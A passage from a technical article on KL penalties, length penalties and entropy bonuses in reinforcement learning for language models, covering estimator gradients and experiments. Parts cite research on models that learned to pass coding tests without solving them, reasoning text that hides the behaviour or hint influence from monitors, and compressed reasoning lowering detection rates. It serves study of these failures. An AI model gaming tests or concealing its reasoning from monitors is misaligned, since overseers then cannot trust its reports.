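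They expect the two to differ for agents that use tools or hold longer conversations, because these agents can reach the same state in more than one way. For example, different sequences of commands can leave a computer in the same condition.

The penalty depends on what the designer counts as the state. If the state is the full transcript, the KL divergences still agree, even if tool outputs are random, because each output has the same probability under both policies given the same transcript and so cancels in the ratio. But the penalty then compares only text. Suppose an agent reaches a point where the reference model would delete a database with probability 0.01, and the policy does so with probability 0.5. This choice adds 1.6 nats, or about 0.0003 nats per token over a 5,000-token session. Later tokens add nothing if the policy then writes what the reference model would write with the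 database gone. If the state is instead the condition of the computer, an occupancy penalty also counts every later step without the database.

### Estimating occupancy

An action penalty is easy to compute because the program can read both models' probabilities directly. In a complex environment, it can't directly compute how often a policy visits a state, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, a discriminator, to predict which of the two policies produced a given state and action. A perfectly trained discriminator outputs the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' occupancy measures. Because the policy keeps changing, the discriminator has to be updated in each round of training with new data from both policies.

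In the glucose task, the discriminator's output was close to the exact log ratio. But chi-squared divergence is sensitive to errors in that output because it uses the ratio itself, not its log. If the discriminator outputs 6 instead of 5, the estimated ratio rises from 148 to 403. The researchers limited how much the discriminator could change any reward and discarded the most extreme 1% of values at each end when estimating the divergence. Without the limit, numerical errors stopped training. Making the limit ten times larger or smaller changed the results little. However, any limit caps the penalty on the most unusual states, where the penalty should be highest.

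*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* uses the same kind of estimate and analyzes how many samples the estimate needs. The error depends on the complexity of the discriminator, not on the number of possible states, but the analysis assumes that the discriminator can represent the true ratio. The ratio is also defined only for states that the reference policy visits, so the discriminator has to extrapolate to any others.

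### The penalty's value and its gradient

Even when a designer has decided what the penalty should compare, the training code may not enforce it. For language models, programs estimate KL divergence from sampled responses, usually with one of three formulas:

$$k_1 = \log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}, \qquad k_2 = \frac{1}{2}\left(\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^2, \qquad k_3 = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi} - 1 + \log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$$

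*Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020) discusses such formulas as ways to estimate the divergence's value. The average of $k_1$ is exactly the KL divergence, but single samples vary a lot and can be negative. $k_2$ is slightly off on average but varies less. $k_3$ is right on average, is never negative, and varies less than $k_1$ when the two models are similar.

In the earlier example, the reference model answers "yes" or "no" with probability 0.5 each, and the policy has moved to 0.9 and 0.1. Both $k_1$ and $k_3$ average 0.37 nats, the true divergence, and $k_2$ averages 0.28. The models are far enough apart that $k_3$ has slightly higher variance than $k_1$.

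A program can apply any of these estimates in two ways. It can deduct the estimate from the reward as a fixed number, as Ziegler and colleagues did with $k_1$, or it can add the formula to the loss and differentiate it. The full gradient of an average over the policy's own samples has two parts:

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[k] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\nabla k] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[k\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)]$$

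Differentiating the KL formula as a loss gives only one part of the gradient, the change in the formula's value on the responses already sampled. Deducting the formula from the reward gives only the other part, the change in how often the policy produces each response.

For $k_1$, the first part is zero. The reference model's probabilities do not depend on the policy's parameters, so $\nabla k_1$ is just $\nabla \log \pi$, and its average over fresh samples is

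$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_y \nabla \pi(y \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

A program that uses $k_1$ directly as a loss therefore logs a correct KL divergence but adds only random noise to training. No cost has shifted, because training never penalized the divergence.

The table shows the expected gradients in the yes-or-no example, where the parameter is the log-odds of "yes". The correct value is 0.198. Positive values move the policy back toward the reference model.

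| Estimator | Deducted from the reward | Used as a loss |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0.198 | 0 |
| $k_2$ | −0.101 | 0.198 |
| $k_3$ | −0.202 | 0.400 |

Deducting $k_3$ from the reward pushes the policy away from the reference model. The policy already answers "no" less often than the reference model does, so $k_3$ is large for that answer, and deducting it makes the policy answer "no" even less often.

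Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* that $k_1$ in the reward and $k_2$ as a loss both give the correct expected gradient on fresh samples. GRPO, a widely used algorithm that compares each answer with others in its group, instead uses $k_3$ as a loss. This multiplies the gradient of each response's log-probability by $1 - \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$, where the correct factor is $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The two factors are nearly equal when $\pi$ is close to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, but for a response that has become 100 times more likely, they are 0.99 and 4.6. For the faulty response that rose from a probability of $e^{-50}$ to 1%, they are 1 and 45, so the $k_3$ loss is weakest against the concentrated changes that KL already penalizes lightly. For a response that has become 100 times less likely, they are −99 and −4.6, so the $k_3$ loss can cause very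 large updates.

In Laidlaw and colleagues' chat experiments, the KL penalty was $k_3$ used as a loss. A chi-squared penalty did better, but they did not compare it with a KL penalty that had the correct gradient.

Another error is treating tokens separately. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) finds that some implementations do this and so compute only part of the gradient. An early token affects which tokens come later, and therefore how much they diverge. If a program penalizes each token only for its own divergence, it does not discourage an early token that leads to large divergence later. Liu and colleagues' proof for $k_2$ treats the whole response as one action, so it does not rule out this error when a program applies $k_2$ token by token.

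Experiments largely match the theory. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model with a KL penalty coefficient of 0.5. With $k_1$ as a loss, training was nearly indistinguishable from training without a penalty. Both $k_2$ and $k_3$ restrained the policy as losses, but $k_2$ kept it closer to the reference model and made rewards less variable.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 7,500 mathematics problems. Training became unstable at several coefficients when $k_1$ was used as a loss, presumably because of the added noise. It partly or completely collapsed when $k_3$ was used in the reward, at every coefficient they tried from 0.05 to 1. Training was stable with $k_1$ in the reward and with $k_3$ as a loss.

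Of the two stable versions, $k_1$ in the reward gave better models than $k_3$ as a loss. At a coefficient of 0.05, the Qwen model's accuracy was on average 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on college science questions outside the training set. For the Llama model, the gains were 16% and 4%. Some of the difference may come from the strength of the penalty, since the same coefficient can penalize more strongly with one formula than with another, and smaller coefficients generally gave better results with both. As the two-part formula implies, adding an estimate to both the reward and the loss restores the correct gradient. In a shorter test with the Qwen model, this combination also beat $k_3$ as a loss.

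These guarantees apply only to samples from the current policy. Large training runs often train on responses from a slightly older version, which makes the gradients incorrect in all four of Shah and colleagues' setups. Using $k_1$ in the reward or $k_3$ as a loss still stabilized such runs, but with incorrect gradients the penalty's coefficient no longer reflects the trade-off the designer intended.

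Researchers have proposed several repairs. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) combines the value of $k_3$ with the gradient of $k_2$. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) multiplies $k_3$ by a factor that always equals 1 but has its own gradient, which supplies the missing second part. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) reduces noise by computing the divergence at each step over all next tokens, not only the sampled one, and derives a correct gradient for this estimate.

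### Reasoning text and final output

Even a correctly computed KL penalty can keep a model's reasoning text close to the reference model's while its behavior changes. In June 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published preliminary experiments showing this in models that learned to pass coding tests without properly solving the problems. With a KL penalty of coefficient 0.02 on all tokens, the reasoning text described the behavior less well than in runs without the penalty. This held for three random seeds of Olmo-3-32b and one of Qwen-2.5-32b, although the Qwen model's text and behavior already mismatched about 70% of the time without the penalty, rising to nearly 100% with it. A designer who added the penalty to keep the reasoning readable and informative could therefore be misled by a low divergence on the reasoning tokens. Applying the penalty only to the output tokens roughly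 halved the mismatch. The researchers hypothesize that the penalty suppresses text about the new behavior. Their tasks were narrow and had easy shortcuts that worked on every problem, and they do not know whether leading developers train with a comparable penalty.

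## Length penalties on answers and reasoning

A length penalty is meant to remove padding, but a shorter answer may also leave out checks, explanations or parts of the requested work.

### Why answers grow

A reward model trained on human choices also learns any preference for length in those choices. Suppose one of two equally good answers is 100 tokens longer, and labelers pick the longer one 60% of the time. The training formula described earlier then gives a reward gap of $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. If the learned reward grows linearly with length, 500 extra tokens add about 2.0, as much as an improvement that labelers would prefer 88% of the time. Adding text is usually easier than improving an answer by that much.

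A verifier ignores length, yet responses often grow during training with verifiable rewards too. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, trace part of this growth to GRPO, which averages the training signal over the tokens of each response. If $A$ is a response's reward relative to its group, the response contributes

$$\frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} A\, \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

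to the update. For a wrong answer with $A = -1$, the weight on each token is −0.01 if the answer has 100 tokens and −0.001 if it has 1,000. Training therefore discourages short wrong answers more strongly than long ones, and the wrong answers that remain tend to be long. For correct answers the effect reverses, because each token of a short one gets a larger push upward. The reward is the same at either length, so a log of rewards would not reveal the problem.

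Their correction, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), divides every response's sum by the same constant, such as the maximum allowed length. It also stops dividing by the group's standard deviation, because that division gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model. In a test on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, responses at first grew along with the reward under both methods. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward began to level off, while Dr. GRPO limited their growth. Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers on the test problems substantially shorter, without harming reasoning performance. Liu, Chen and colleagues found the same averaging in five open-source implementations of PPO, an older algorithm whose published formula doesn't include it.

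The averaging can also shorten a model's responses. When Arora and Zanette trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the length penalty set to zero, its responses got 15% shorter on average across three mathematics benchmarks. With the corrected averaging, they changed by only 0.6%. The model already solved most of the problems, so the bias toward short correct answers probably outweighed the bias toward long wrong ones. Even with the correction, though, responses got 12% shorter on grade-school problems and 8% longer on competition problems. A designer who compares a penalized model only with the untrained one may therefore credit the penalty with shortening that the averaging caused.

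*Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) describes the same pattern, in which training only on correct answers favors shorter responses and training only on wrong ones favors longer responses. When the researchers repeated their comparison of the two kinds of training using the corrected loss, the performance trends stayed the same, so the length bias did not explain them.

### Formatting after a length control

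Suppose a designer cancels the reward model's length bias by subtracting 0.0041 per token. The reward model may also give higher scores to lists and bold text. If turning a paragraph into a list raises its score by 0.30 and adds 10 tokens, the policy still gains about 0.26 after the penalty.

A length penalty makes formatting more attractive only if formatting substitutes for length, for instance because either one is enough to make an answer look thorough. If a list adds 0.10 to the score of a long answer but 0.30 to the score of a short one, a penalty that shortens answers also triples the reward for lists. The reader may then get a shorter answer made of fragments instead of a connected explanation.

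Evaluations based on human preferences have the same gap if they adjust only for length. Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, introduced rankings in 2024 that adjust for length, headers, lists and bold text. In its first analysis, length had by far the largest effect on votes, and formatting had smaller effects at a given length. A developer who optimized for a ranking adjusted only for length would therefore still have a reason to add formatting. This is evidence of an incentive, but showing an actual shift would require training the same model with and without the length control and counting the lists and bold phrases in its answers.

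### What a shorter response leaves out

In early 2026, two researchers looked for side effects of a length penalty on Qwen3-4B, a reasoning model with 4 billion parameters. They trained it on about 2,400 mathematics problems with Arora and Zanette's reward,

$$\text{accuracy} \times (1 - \alpha\, \sigma(z))$$

where accuracy is 1 or 0 and $\sigma(z)$ is the relative-length term defined earlier. The count includes both the reasoning text and the final answer. Their strongest penalties cut the model's output to about 15% of its original length.

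Accuracy on a 2025 mathematics competition did not noticeably decline during training. The researchers meant this as a basic check and sampled only one response per problem at each stage. The competition has 30 problems, so one changed answer moves the score by more than 3 percentage points.

**Checking.** The researchers also gave the model a 2,500-token text containing one misspelled word and asked how many spelling errors there were. The original model answered correctly in 94% of runs, typically by reciting and checking every word. After 100 training steps with $\alpha = 0.4$, accuracy was 84%. In half of the failures, the model had gone through the text paragraph by paragraph and found no errors. This approach appeared at the start of its reasoning, so the penalty had affected its overall plan as well as its wording. Prompting it to think step by step restored the word-by-word method.

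The drop is about 2.3 standard deviations, based on 100 runs of each model with a single text. The baseline was the model before any reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the length penalty from the effect of further training on mathematics. Still, one would expect a length penalty to favor a method that uses far fewer tokens, as happened here. The training reward never included spelling, so the optimizer didn't directly trade spelling accuracy for tokens. It apparently strengthened a habit that worked for mathematics and also appeared on other tasks. Checking the task term on the training problems could not have revealed the effect on spelling.

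In another test, the model had to turn one method of a program into a standalone function and return the complete revised code. On two tasks, the most heavily penalized model wrote the new function correctly but often stopped copying the program at the point where the old method had been. None of the missing methods needed changes. When the researchers rearranged the code so that a later method did need an edit, performance recovered fully.

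The model had left out the part of the job that required no thought, which is less serious than leaving out a needed change. But the user had asked for complete code and would have to restore the missing part. A judge model could not predict from the reasoning text that the answer would be incomplete.

The clearest evidence of lost explanations comes from 2,500 requests involving fraud and deception. With a length penalty, all three models tested gave more terse refusals and fewer refusals with an explanation, while the share of requests they complied with hardly changed. A terse refusal may be all that a malicious user should get, but it tells someone with a legitimate request less about what the model could help with.

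Ordinary answers showed no comparable loss. On 100 conversations with real users, a judge model compared the penalized Qwen model's final answers with those of a model trained without the penalty. It found little difference in invented facts, confusion, tone or the amount of information. The judge did not read the reasoning, so this test cannot show whether the reasoning became harder to follow.

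**Readability.** One of the methods in *Correct, Concise and Complete* first trains the model to omit the summary at the end of its reasoning. This shortened responses by about 10% without lowering accuracy, which suggests that the summary did not help the model reach its answer. The researchers warn that omitting it might make the reasoning harder to read, but they did not test this with readers.

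Evidence on follow-up questions is also missing, because the chat comparison used single-turn prompts and the mathematics benchmarks end when the model answers. Researchers could measure any work shifted to later turns by letting users continue until they have a usable result, then counting all the tokens in the conversation or timing it.

**Text outside the counted region.** A model can also move work from its reasoning into its final answer. In an example from Arora and Zanette, a model trained with $\alpha = 0.4$ is asked to convert \$150 into pounds and another \$150 into euros, then find the difference. Its reasoning contains only a plan to convert each amount and subtract. The calculations, which give 91.46 and 113.64, appear in the final answer.

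The penalty counts the whole response, so moving arithmetic from the reasoning into the answer doesn't lower it. If a designer counted only the reasoning text, moving 200 tokens of arithmetic into the answer would lower the measured length by 200 without shortening the response. A monitor that read only the reasoning would also miss those calculations. One example can't show how often this happens or whether the penalty caused it, but it does show that the same work can appear in either the reasoning or the answer.

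### Does brevity make reasoning text less faithful?

Roughly, reasoning text is faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. In a common test, researchers ask a model the same multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors one of the options. If the model switches to the hinted option, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning text mentions that influence.

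Arora and Zanette concluded that length penalties made reasoning text less faithful. The Qwen3-4B researchers found the opposite, both in their own models and in Arora and Zanette's. Much of the disagreement comes from how they defined faithfulness. Arora and Zanette searched the text for words such as "Stanford" and "professor", so any mention counted. The Qwen3-4B researchers had a language model judge the text, which counted as faithful only if it included a statement that the answer depended on the hint. Text that mentions the professor's opinion but then includes a decision to reason independently is faithful only by the first definition.

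Both findings can be true of the same model. Suppose a model switches to the hinted answer 100 times. Before training, 60 of the texts mention the hint and 10 of them say the answer depends on it. Afterward, 45 mention it and 20 say the answer depends on it. Faithfulness has fallen from 60% to 45% by the first measure and risen from 10% to 20% by the second.

When the later researchers applied the keyword method to Arora and Zanette's models, their results agreed with the earlier ones within the margin of error for all but one model. To get this match, they also had to move the hint from the middle of the prompt, where their main experiments had placed it. Rates were quite different depending on whether the hint came at the start, middle or end. A single faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without the exact prompt and scoring rule.

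The rise by the stricter definition could have happened just because the model learned to write more short responses, if short responses were already more faithful. To test this, the researchers grouped the original Qwen model's responses by length, measured how often the responses in each group were faithful, and reweighted these rates to match the lengths of the trained model's responses.

For example, suppose half of the original model's responses are short, and 20% of the short ones and 10% of the long ones are faithful, for 15% overall. If 80% of the trained model's responses are short, the change in lengths alone would raise the overall rate to 18%. If the measured rate is 22%, four of the seven points of increase remain unexplained. In the experiment, the change in lengths left about 59% of the rise unexplained at the strongest penalty.

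The test rules out length as the full explanation, but it doesn't establish that length caused the other 41%. The researchers looked for other causes, including how often the model reconsidered a step, but found no convincing one. Faithfulness peaked at about the same response length in all versions of the model, so a penalty that pushed responses well below that length might reverse the trend.

They also asked the models afterward whether the hint had significantly influenced them, and reversed the question in a second version to offset any tendency to say yes. If the original reasoning had mentioned the hint, penalized models were more likely to admit using it. This remained true when the penalized model answered questions about the original model's reasoning text, so the difference did not come only from the text.

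Another experiment, summarized by the website NeuronFeed, supports Arora and Zanette's conclusion. Models mentioned misleading hints 7 to 35 percentage points less often in compressed reasoning, but the hints changed their final answers almost as often as before. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, a monitor's detection rate fell from 69% to 49%. The researchers also cut full-length reasoning to the same length by deleting random sentences, but this did not account for the whole difference. These results concern mentions and detection, so they don't directly contradict a rise in explicit admissions.

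*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) challenges both scoring rules by arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For instance, a hint might lead a model to consider a relevant fact, and the written reasoning could then accurately describe how that fact supports the answer.

The most useful definition depends on what the designer wants from the text. Someone monitoring a model for outside influence benefits from any mention of the hint, even if the model claims to disregard it. If the model mentions the hint less often but is influenced by it just as much, the length penalty has made the model harder to monitor, as a KL penalty on reasoning text can. Someone who wants an accurate account of why the model chose an answer may care more about explicit admissions, which became more common in the Qwen3-4B experiment. All of these tests use planted hints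 in multiple-choice questions, and both sides of the dispute relied on small models.

### Comparing penalty designs

Length penalties differ in which tokens they penalize. Arora and Zanette penalize correct answers according to their length relative to other correct answers. *Correct, Concise and Complete* penalizes the share of a correct response that comes after the first correct answer. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the penalty among reasoning steps, giving a larger share to steps that contribute less. *DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses truncation, which gives no reward to any response over a fixed length limit.

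The table shows results averaged over each paper's own benchmarks. "DeepSeek 7B" is a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1.

| Penalty | Model | Change in tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative length of correct answers, $\alpha = 0.2$ | DeepSeek 7B | −48% | 4% lower, in relative terms |
| Tokens after the first correct answer | Qwen3-8B | −23% | 69.9% → 69.0% |
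| Stepwise charges | DeepSeek 7B | −50% | 57.8% → 59.5% |
| Truncation with improved training | DeepSeek 7B | more than −70% | no loss |

These figures can't be used to rank the penalties, because the benchmarks and training methods differ. Arora and Zanette trained for 100 steps, Li and colleagues for 623, and Liu, Dong and colleagues for 450. In one of the truncation experiments, accuracy fell at first and began to recover only after about 100 steps, so training duration may explain some of the difference.

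**Penalizing only correct answers.** If the length penalty applies only to correct answers, a model cannot raise its reward by shortening a wrong one, which removes the incentive behind the training collapses described earlier. But because the penalty depends on relative length, it favors shorter answers no matter how short they already are. At $\alpha = 0.4$, three correct answers of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens receive rewards of 0.91, 0.80 and 0.69, and so do three of 100, 101 and 102 tokens. The model can keep raising its reward by dropping checks or explanations, as long as the final answer stays correct.

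As in the abstention experiments, dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation can cancel the designer's coefficient, $\alpha$. Suppose every answer in a group is correct and the rewards are spread evenly between $1 - \alpha$ and 1. With the division, the shortest answer gets an advantage of $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$ whatever $\alpha$ is, compared with $\alpha/2$ without it, or 0.025 at $\alpha = 0.05$. When Arora and Zanette tried the division, responses quickly became much shorter and accuracy dropped sharply, so they left it out.

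**Charging after the first correct answer.** If a response $y$ is correct, the deduction is

$$\lambda\, \frac{|y| - |y_{\text{first}}|}{|y|}$$

where $|y_{\text{first}}|$ is the number of tokens up to the first correct answer, and the researchers set $\lambda$ to 1. If the model first writes a wrong answer and then corrects it, the correction costs nothing. On one competition problem, the original model checked its answer seven times after finding it, while a model trained to omit the summary and then penalized this way went straight to the final answer.

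This formula depends on the order of the text. Suppose a model states the correct answer after 1,000 tokens and spends another 1,000 checking it, for a deduction of 0.5. If it does the same checks before stating the answer, the response is still 2,000 tokens long, but the deduction is almost zero. Adding 2,000 tokens of padding before the answer in the first response would also lower the deduction, to 0.25. The average response did get shorter in the experiments, so this was not the main thing the models learned. To rule it out, a designer should also track the length before the first answer.

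The more precise target showed little benefit over a simple limit. Without the preliminary training on short examples, this penalty gave Qwen3-8B an average accuracy of 68.8% with 6,303 tokens per response, while truncation at 8,000 tokens gave 68.6% with 6,337. A stricter schedule that lowered the limit from 8,000 to 4,000 tokens cut responses to 5,434 tokens but reduced accuracy on a 2025 mathematics competition from 68.5% to 55.5%.

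**Stepwise penalties.** Li and colleagues divide the reasoning into steps of about 350 tokens and measure how much each step raises the model's log-probability for the known correct answer. The total penalty is the percentage by which the response exceeds the median length of correct responses in its group. Each step's share is proportional to $e^{-g/\tau}$, where $g$ is the step's gain in log-probability and $\tau$ is a constant. With gains of 1, 0 and 0 and $\tau = 1$, the shares are about 16%, 42% and 42%. If the response is 50% longer than the median, the penalties are about 0.08, 0.21 and 0.21. A separate term rewards steps that raise the probability above its previous highest value.

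The gains do seem to identify useful steps. When the researchers deleted a late step and let the model continue from there, accuracy fell by 11.6 percentage points for high-gain steps, 5.5 for random ones and 1.3 for low-gain ones. They also compared several penalties on a model with 1.5 billion parameters:

| Training | Average tokens | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9,988 | 42.3% |
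| Penalty on the whole response | 5,146 | 42.6% |
| Step rewards, no length penalty | 6,613 | 45.7% |
| Step rewards, fixed charge per step | 2,930 | 42.7% |
| Step rewards, excess charged equally to all steps | 5,499 | 46.3% |
| Step rewards, excess charged mostly to low-gain steps | 4,367 | 46.5% |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from rewarding useful steps, since accuracy reached 45.7% before the researchers added any length penalty. Penalizing low-gain steps more heavily mainly reduced length, cutting the average token count by about a fifth compared with penalizing all steps equally.

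A check that finds no error has a gain of about zero, so it receives one of the largest penalties, but the model cannot know beforehand which checks will find an error. An explanation written for a human reader also has little gain if it does not make the correct answer more probable, even though a lucky guess can have a large gain. The model could also move text into the final answer. This would increase the total penalty, but the method assigns that penalty only to the reasoning steps, so training does not directly discourage the added tokens.

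**Truncation.** Liu, Dong and colleagues argue that simple truncation reduces accuracy mostly because of poor optimization. Early in training, for nearly half of the prompts, all 16 responses received zero reward, mostly because they exceeded the limit, so those prompts provided no learning signal. Later, for about 40% of the prompts, all 16 responses earned full reward. In a run that did not correct for this, responses settled at about 2,000 tokens, although the limit was 4,000. The truncation penalty is the same at both lengths, so it created no incentive to stop at 2,000.

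The researchers replaced prompts whose responses all earned the same reward. They also normalized rewards over the whole batch and changed an update limit that had mostly affected words such as "wait" and "alternatively". Responses then shortened quickly and later grew to use more of the allowance. With these changes, more elaborate length penalties no longer improved the combination of accuracy and length, and only let a designer choose a different balance between the two.

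Like the 12,000-token threshold penalty described earlier, truncation does not penalize padding below the limit. On a hard problem, a model can drop checks or explanations to fit. A per-response limit also doesn't restrict the number of responses. Liu, Dong and colleagues report that drawing several short responses in parallel gave 27% higher accuracy than the original model in the same amount of time on a mathematics competition. That helps a user who is waiting, but sixteen responses of 2,000 tokens still total 32,000 tokens, and a designer who wanted to reduce computation would have to count them all.

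## Entropy bonuses and randomness that explores nothing

Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's responses more alike. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) found that outputs sampled from the same prompt became steadily more similar during training, in both meaning and style. Designers add an entropy bonus to keep the policy trying different solutions, but the policy earns the bonus for any randomness, and some kinds are much easier to produce than a new solution.

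### The cheapest source of entropy

Suppose a policy is certain of its next token, and training then moves 1% of the probability evenly onto 150,000 tokens that make no sense there. The entropy at that step rises from zero to

$$-0.99 \ln 0.99 - 0.01 \ln\frac{0.01}{150{,}000} \approx 0.010 + 0.165 = 0.175 \text{ nats}$$

If the same 1% went to one sensible alternative, the entropy would be only 0.056 nats. With the 1% spread across nonsense tokens, the policy draws any particular one about once in 15 million steps, but it draws some nonsense token about once in 100 steps. The chance of drawing none in 500 steps is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%.

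The leak adds about 88 nats over those 500 steps. An even choice between two proof strategies adds 0.69 nats at a single step, so a response would need about 126 such choices to get the same bonus. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, contrast long chains of reasoning, where one wrong token can ruin everything after it, with classic video games, where an agent has about ten actions and can often recover from a bad one.

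An ideal optimizer would rarely make this trade. If the coefficient is 0.005 and the bonus uses the average entropy per token, the leak adds less than 0.001 to the objective, while a policy that solved half its problems would lose almost 0.5 in task reward. The leak improves the objective only where there is little task reward to lose, such as on problems the policy almost never solves or in parts of a response that don't affect the score.

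*Re:Form* (2025) describes what looks like the second case. The researchers trained models to write formal specifications in Dafny, a programming language with an automatic verifier. The starting model kept writing after it had finished the program in about 1% of outputs. After reinforcement learning with an entropy coefficient of 0.02, it did so in about 80%. If a program has 200 tokens with an entropy of 0.1 nats each, adding 200 tokens at 2 nats each raises the average from 0.1 to 1.05 without changing the program.

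The bonus also produced some real exploration. The model trained with it was more likely than the starting model to produce at least one specification as strong as the reference in 128 attempts. A model trained without the bonus did not exceed what the starting model achieved in 16 attempts. However, the bonus made training highly unstable.

### Entropy bonuses in training

Training can add far more randomness than the objective justifies. When Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy coefficient of 0.005, the model's entropy exploded at step 40, which did not happen with a coefficient of 0.001. On a competition problem, the original model had put almost all the probability for the first token on a few sensible words. After the explosion, the probability was spread nearly uniformly over the whole vocabulary, and the answer was mostly meaningless, with high entropy at almost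 every position. Jiang and colleagues suggest that an odd token makes the next one harder to predict, so uncertainty grows along the response.

The exploded policy probably scores worse on the stated objective than the original model. Even a uniform distribution over 150,000 tokens has an entropy of only 11.9 nats, which gives a bonus of about 0.06 at this coefficient. The original model answered about 21% of benchmark questions correctly, for a reward of about 0.21. This makes the explosion a failure of training, like the collapse into abstention described earlier. It likely happens in part because the entropy gradient acts on every token in the vocabulary at every step, while the task reward directly affects only the tokens the policy samples.

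Huang and colleagues tested whether the harm from an entropy bonus depends on response length. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics and on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, under various response-length limits. At the shortest limits, 512 tokens for mathematics and 32 for Countdown, bonus coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 improved accuracy. At limits of 4,096 tokens or more, every coefficient they tried lowered accuracy in mathematics. On Countdown, a coefficient of 0.01 lowered accuracy by 30 percentage points at 32 tokens and from 64.1% to zero at 512.

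This pattern fits the leakage account. If 0.01% of the probability leaks at each step, a response has a 95% chance of avoiding nonsense tokens for 512 steps but only a 66% chance over 4,096. A small leak can't have spoiled the test answers directly, because the tests sampled only from the most likely tokens, which together made up 70% of the probability. But it could have spoiled the training samples, which came from the full distribution. A mild bonus also did little harm. In the main comparison, which used long limits, a coefficient of 0.001 lowered the small model's accuracy by 0.4 points in mathematics and 0.9 on Countdown, and raised a 7-billion-parameter model's by 0.1 and 0.2.

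An entropy bonus coefficient that works on one dataset may not work on another. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its first reasoning models, lists the entropy bonus among its unsuccessful approaches. When the developers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone, entropy fell despite the bonus. When they trained it on mathematics and code with the same coefficient, entropy rose too far. The coefficient only controls how strongly the bonus pushes entropy up, and the task reward pushes it down by an amount that depends on the data.

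The developers instead relaxed a limit on how much one update can raise a token's probability. If a token's probability is 0.01, the training objective rewards raising it to at most 0.012 under a 20% limit, or 0.0128 under a 28% limit. The higher limit helps rare tokens in responses that earned an above-average reward, without rewarding randomness itself. The developers still had to adjust the limit between 26% and 28% during training to keep entropy stable.

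An ordinary entropy bonus may do little even when it doesn't destabilize training. In *DyJR* (2026), accuracy was 29.7% with the bonus and 29.8% without it. In *The Illusion of Diversity*, Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that the bonus raised average accuracy by 0.3 points in models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, but lowered the chance that at least one of 32 attempts was correct, from 70.1% to 69.5% and from 77.2% to 76.9%, respectively. That chance should have risen if the bonus had led the models to try more approaches. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* concludes that designers need to decide where to apply the bonus as well as how strongly.

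### Restricting the bonus to plausible tokens

The simplest repair excludes implausible tokens. At each step, the program lists the tokens from most to least likely and keeps the smallest set $S$ whose probabilities add up to, say, 99%. It then rescales these probabilities to add up to one and computes the entropy from them:

$$H' = -\sum_{v \in S} p'(v) \log p'(v), \qquad p'(v) = \frac{\pi(v)}{\sum_{u \in S} \pi(u)}$$

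The 1% of probability that leaks to other tokens now earns no bonus, because the set contains only the one sensible token, which already has 99%. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) gives a related argument for a smaller set. An ordinary bonus pulls every token toward the same tiny probability, which greatly distorts the policy for little benefit when only a few tokens are good.

Huang and colleagues tested this 99% rule and a version that always keeps the two most likely tokens. The table shows their results for the 99% rule. The last column is the score from a reward model trained on preference data.

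| Model and training | Mathematics | Countdown | Preference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, no bonus | 57.0% | 64.1% | 3.24 |
| Ordinary bonus | 56.6% | 63.2% | 3.19 |
| Bonus on plausible tokens | 58.3% | 67.0% | 3.88 |
| 7 billion parameters, no bonus | 73.5% | 72.4% | 2.88 |
| Ordinary bonus | 73.7% | 72.6% | 2.87 |
| Bonus on plausible tokens | 74.3% | 75.3% | 3.03 |

Widening the set reduced the benefit. With a threshold of 99.9%, the small model's Countdown accuracy fell from 67.0% to 65.7%, as one would expect if the least likely tokens caused the problem.

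The comparison is not quite even, because Huang and colleagues scale up the restricted entropy so that its maximum matches that of the full vocabulary. With two tokens, this multiplies it by about 17, so the same coefficient has a much stronger effect. Shifting probability from the top token to the second can also be harmful. If a model is copying the digit 7 and its second choice is 1, the bonus rewards making a copying error more likely. This may be why the two-token version was unstable on Countdown, where the average probability of the model's top choice dropped to about 0.67 midway through training. The 99% rule avoids the problem when the model is very confident, but if the policy becomes less certain for other reasons, more tokens enter the rule's set and start to count toward the bonus.

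These experiments measured accuracy and reward, not the number of different solutions. A restricted bonus keeps the text sensible, but the policy can still earn it by alternating between "therefore" and "so".

### Restricting the bonus to decision points

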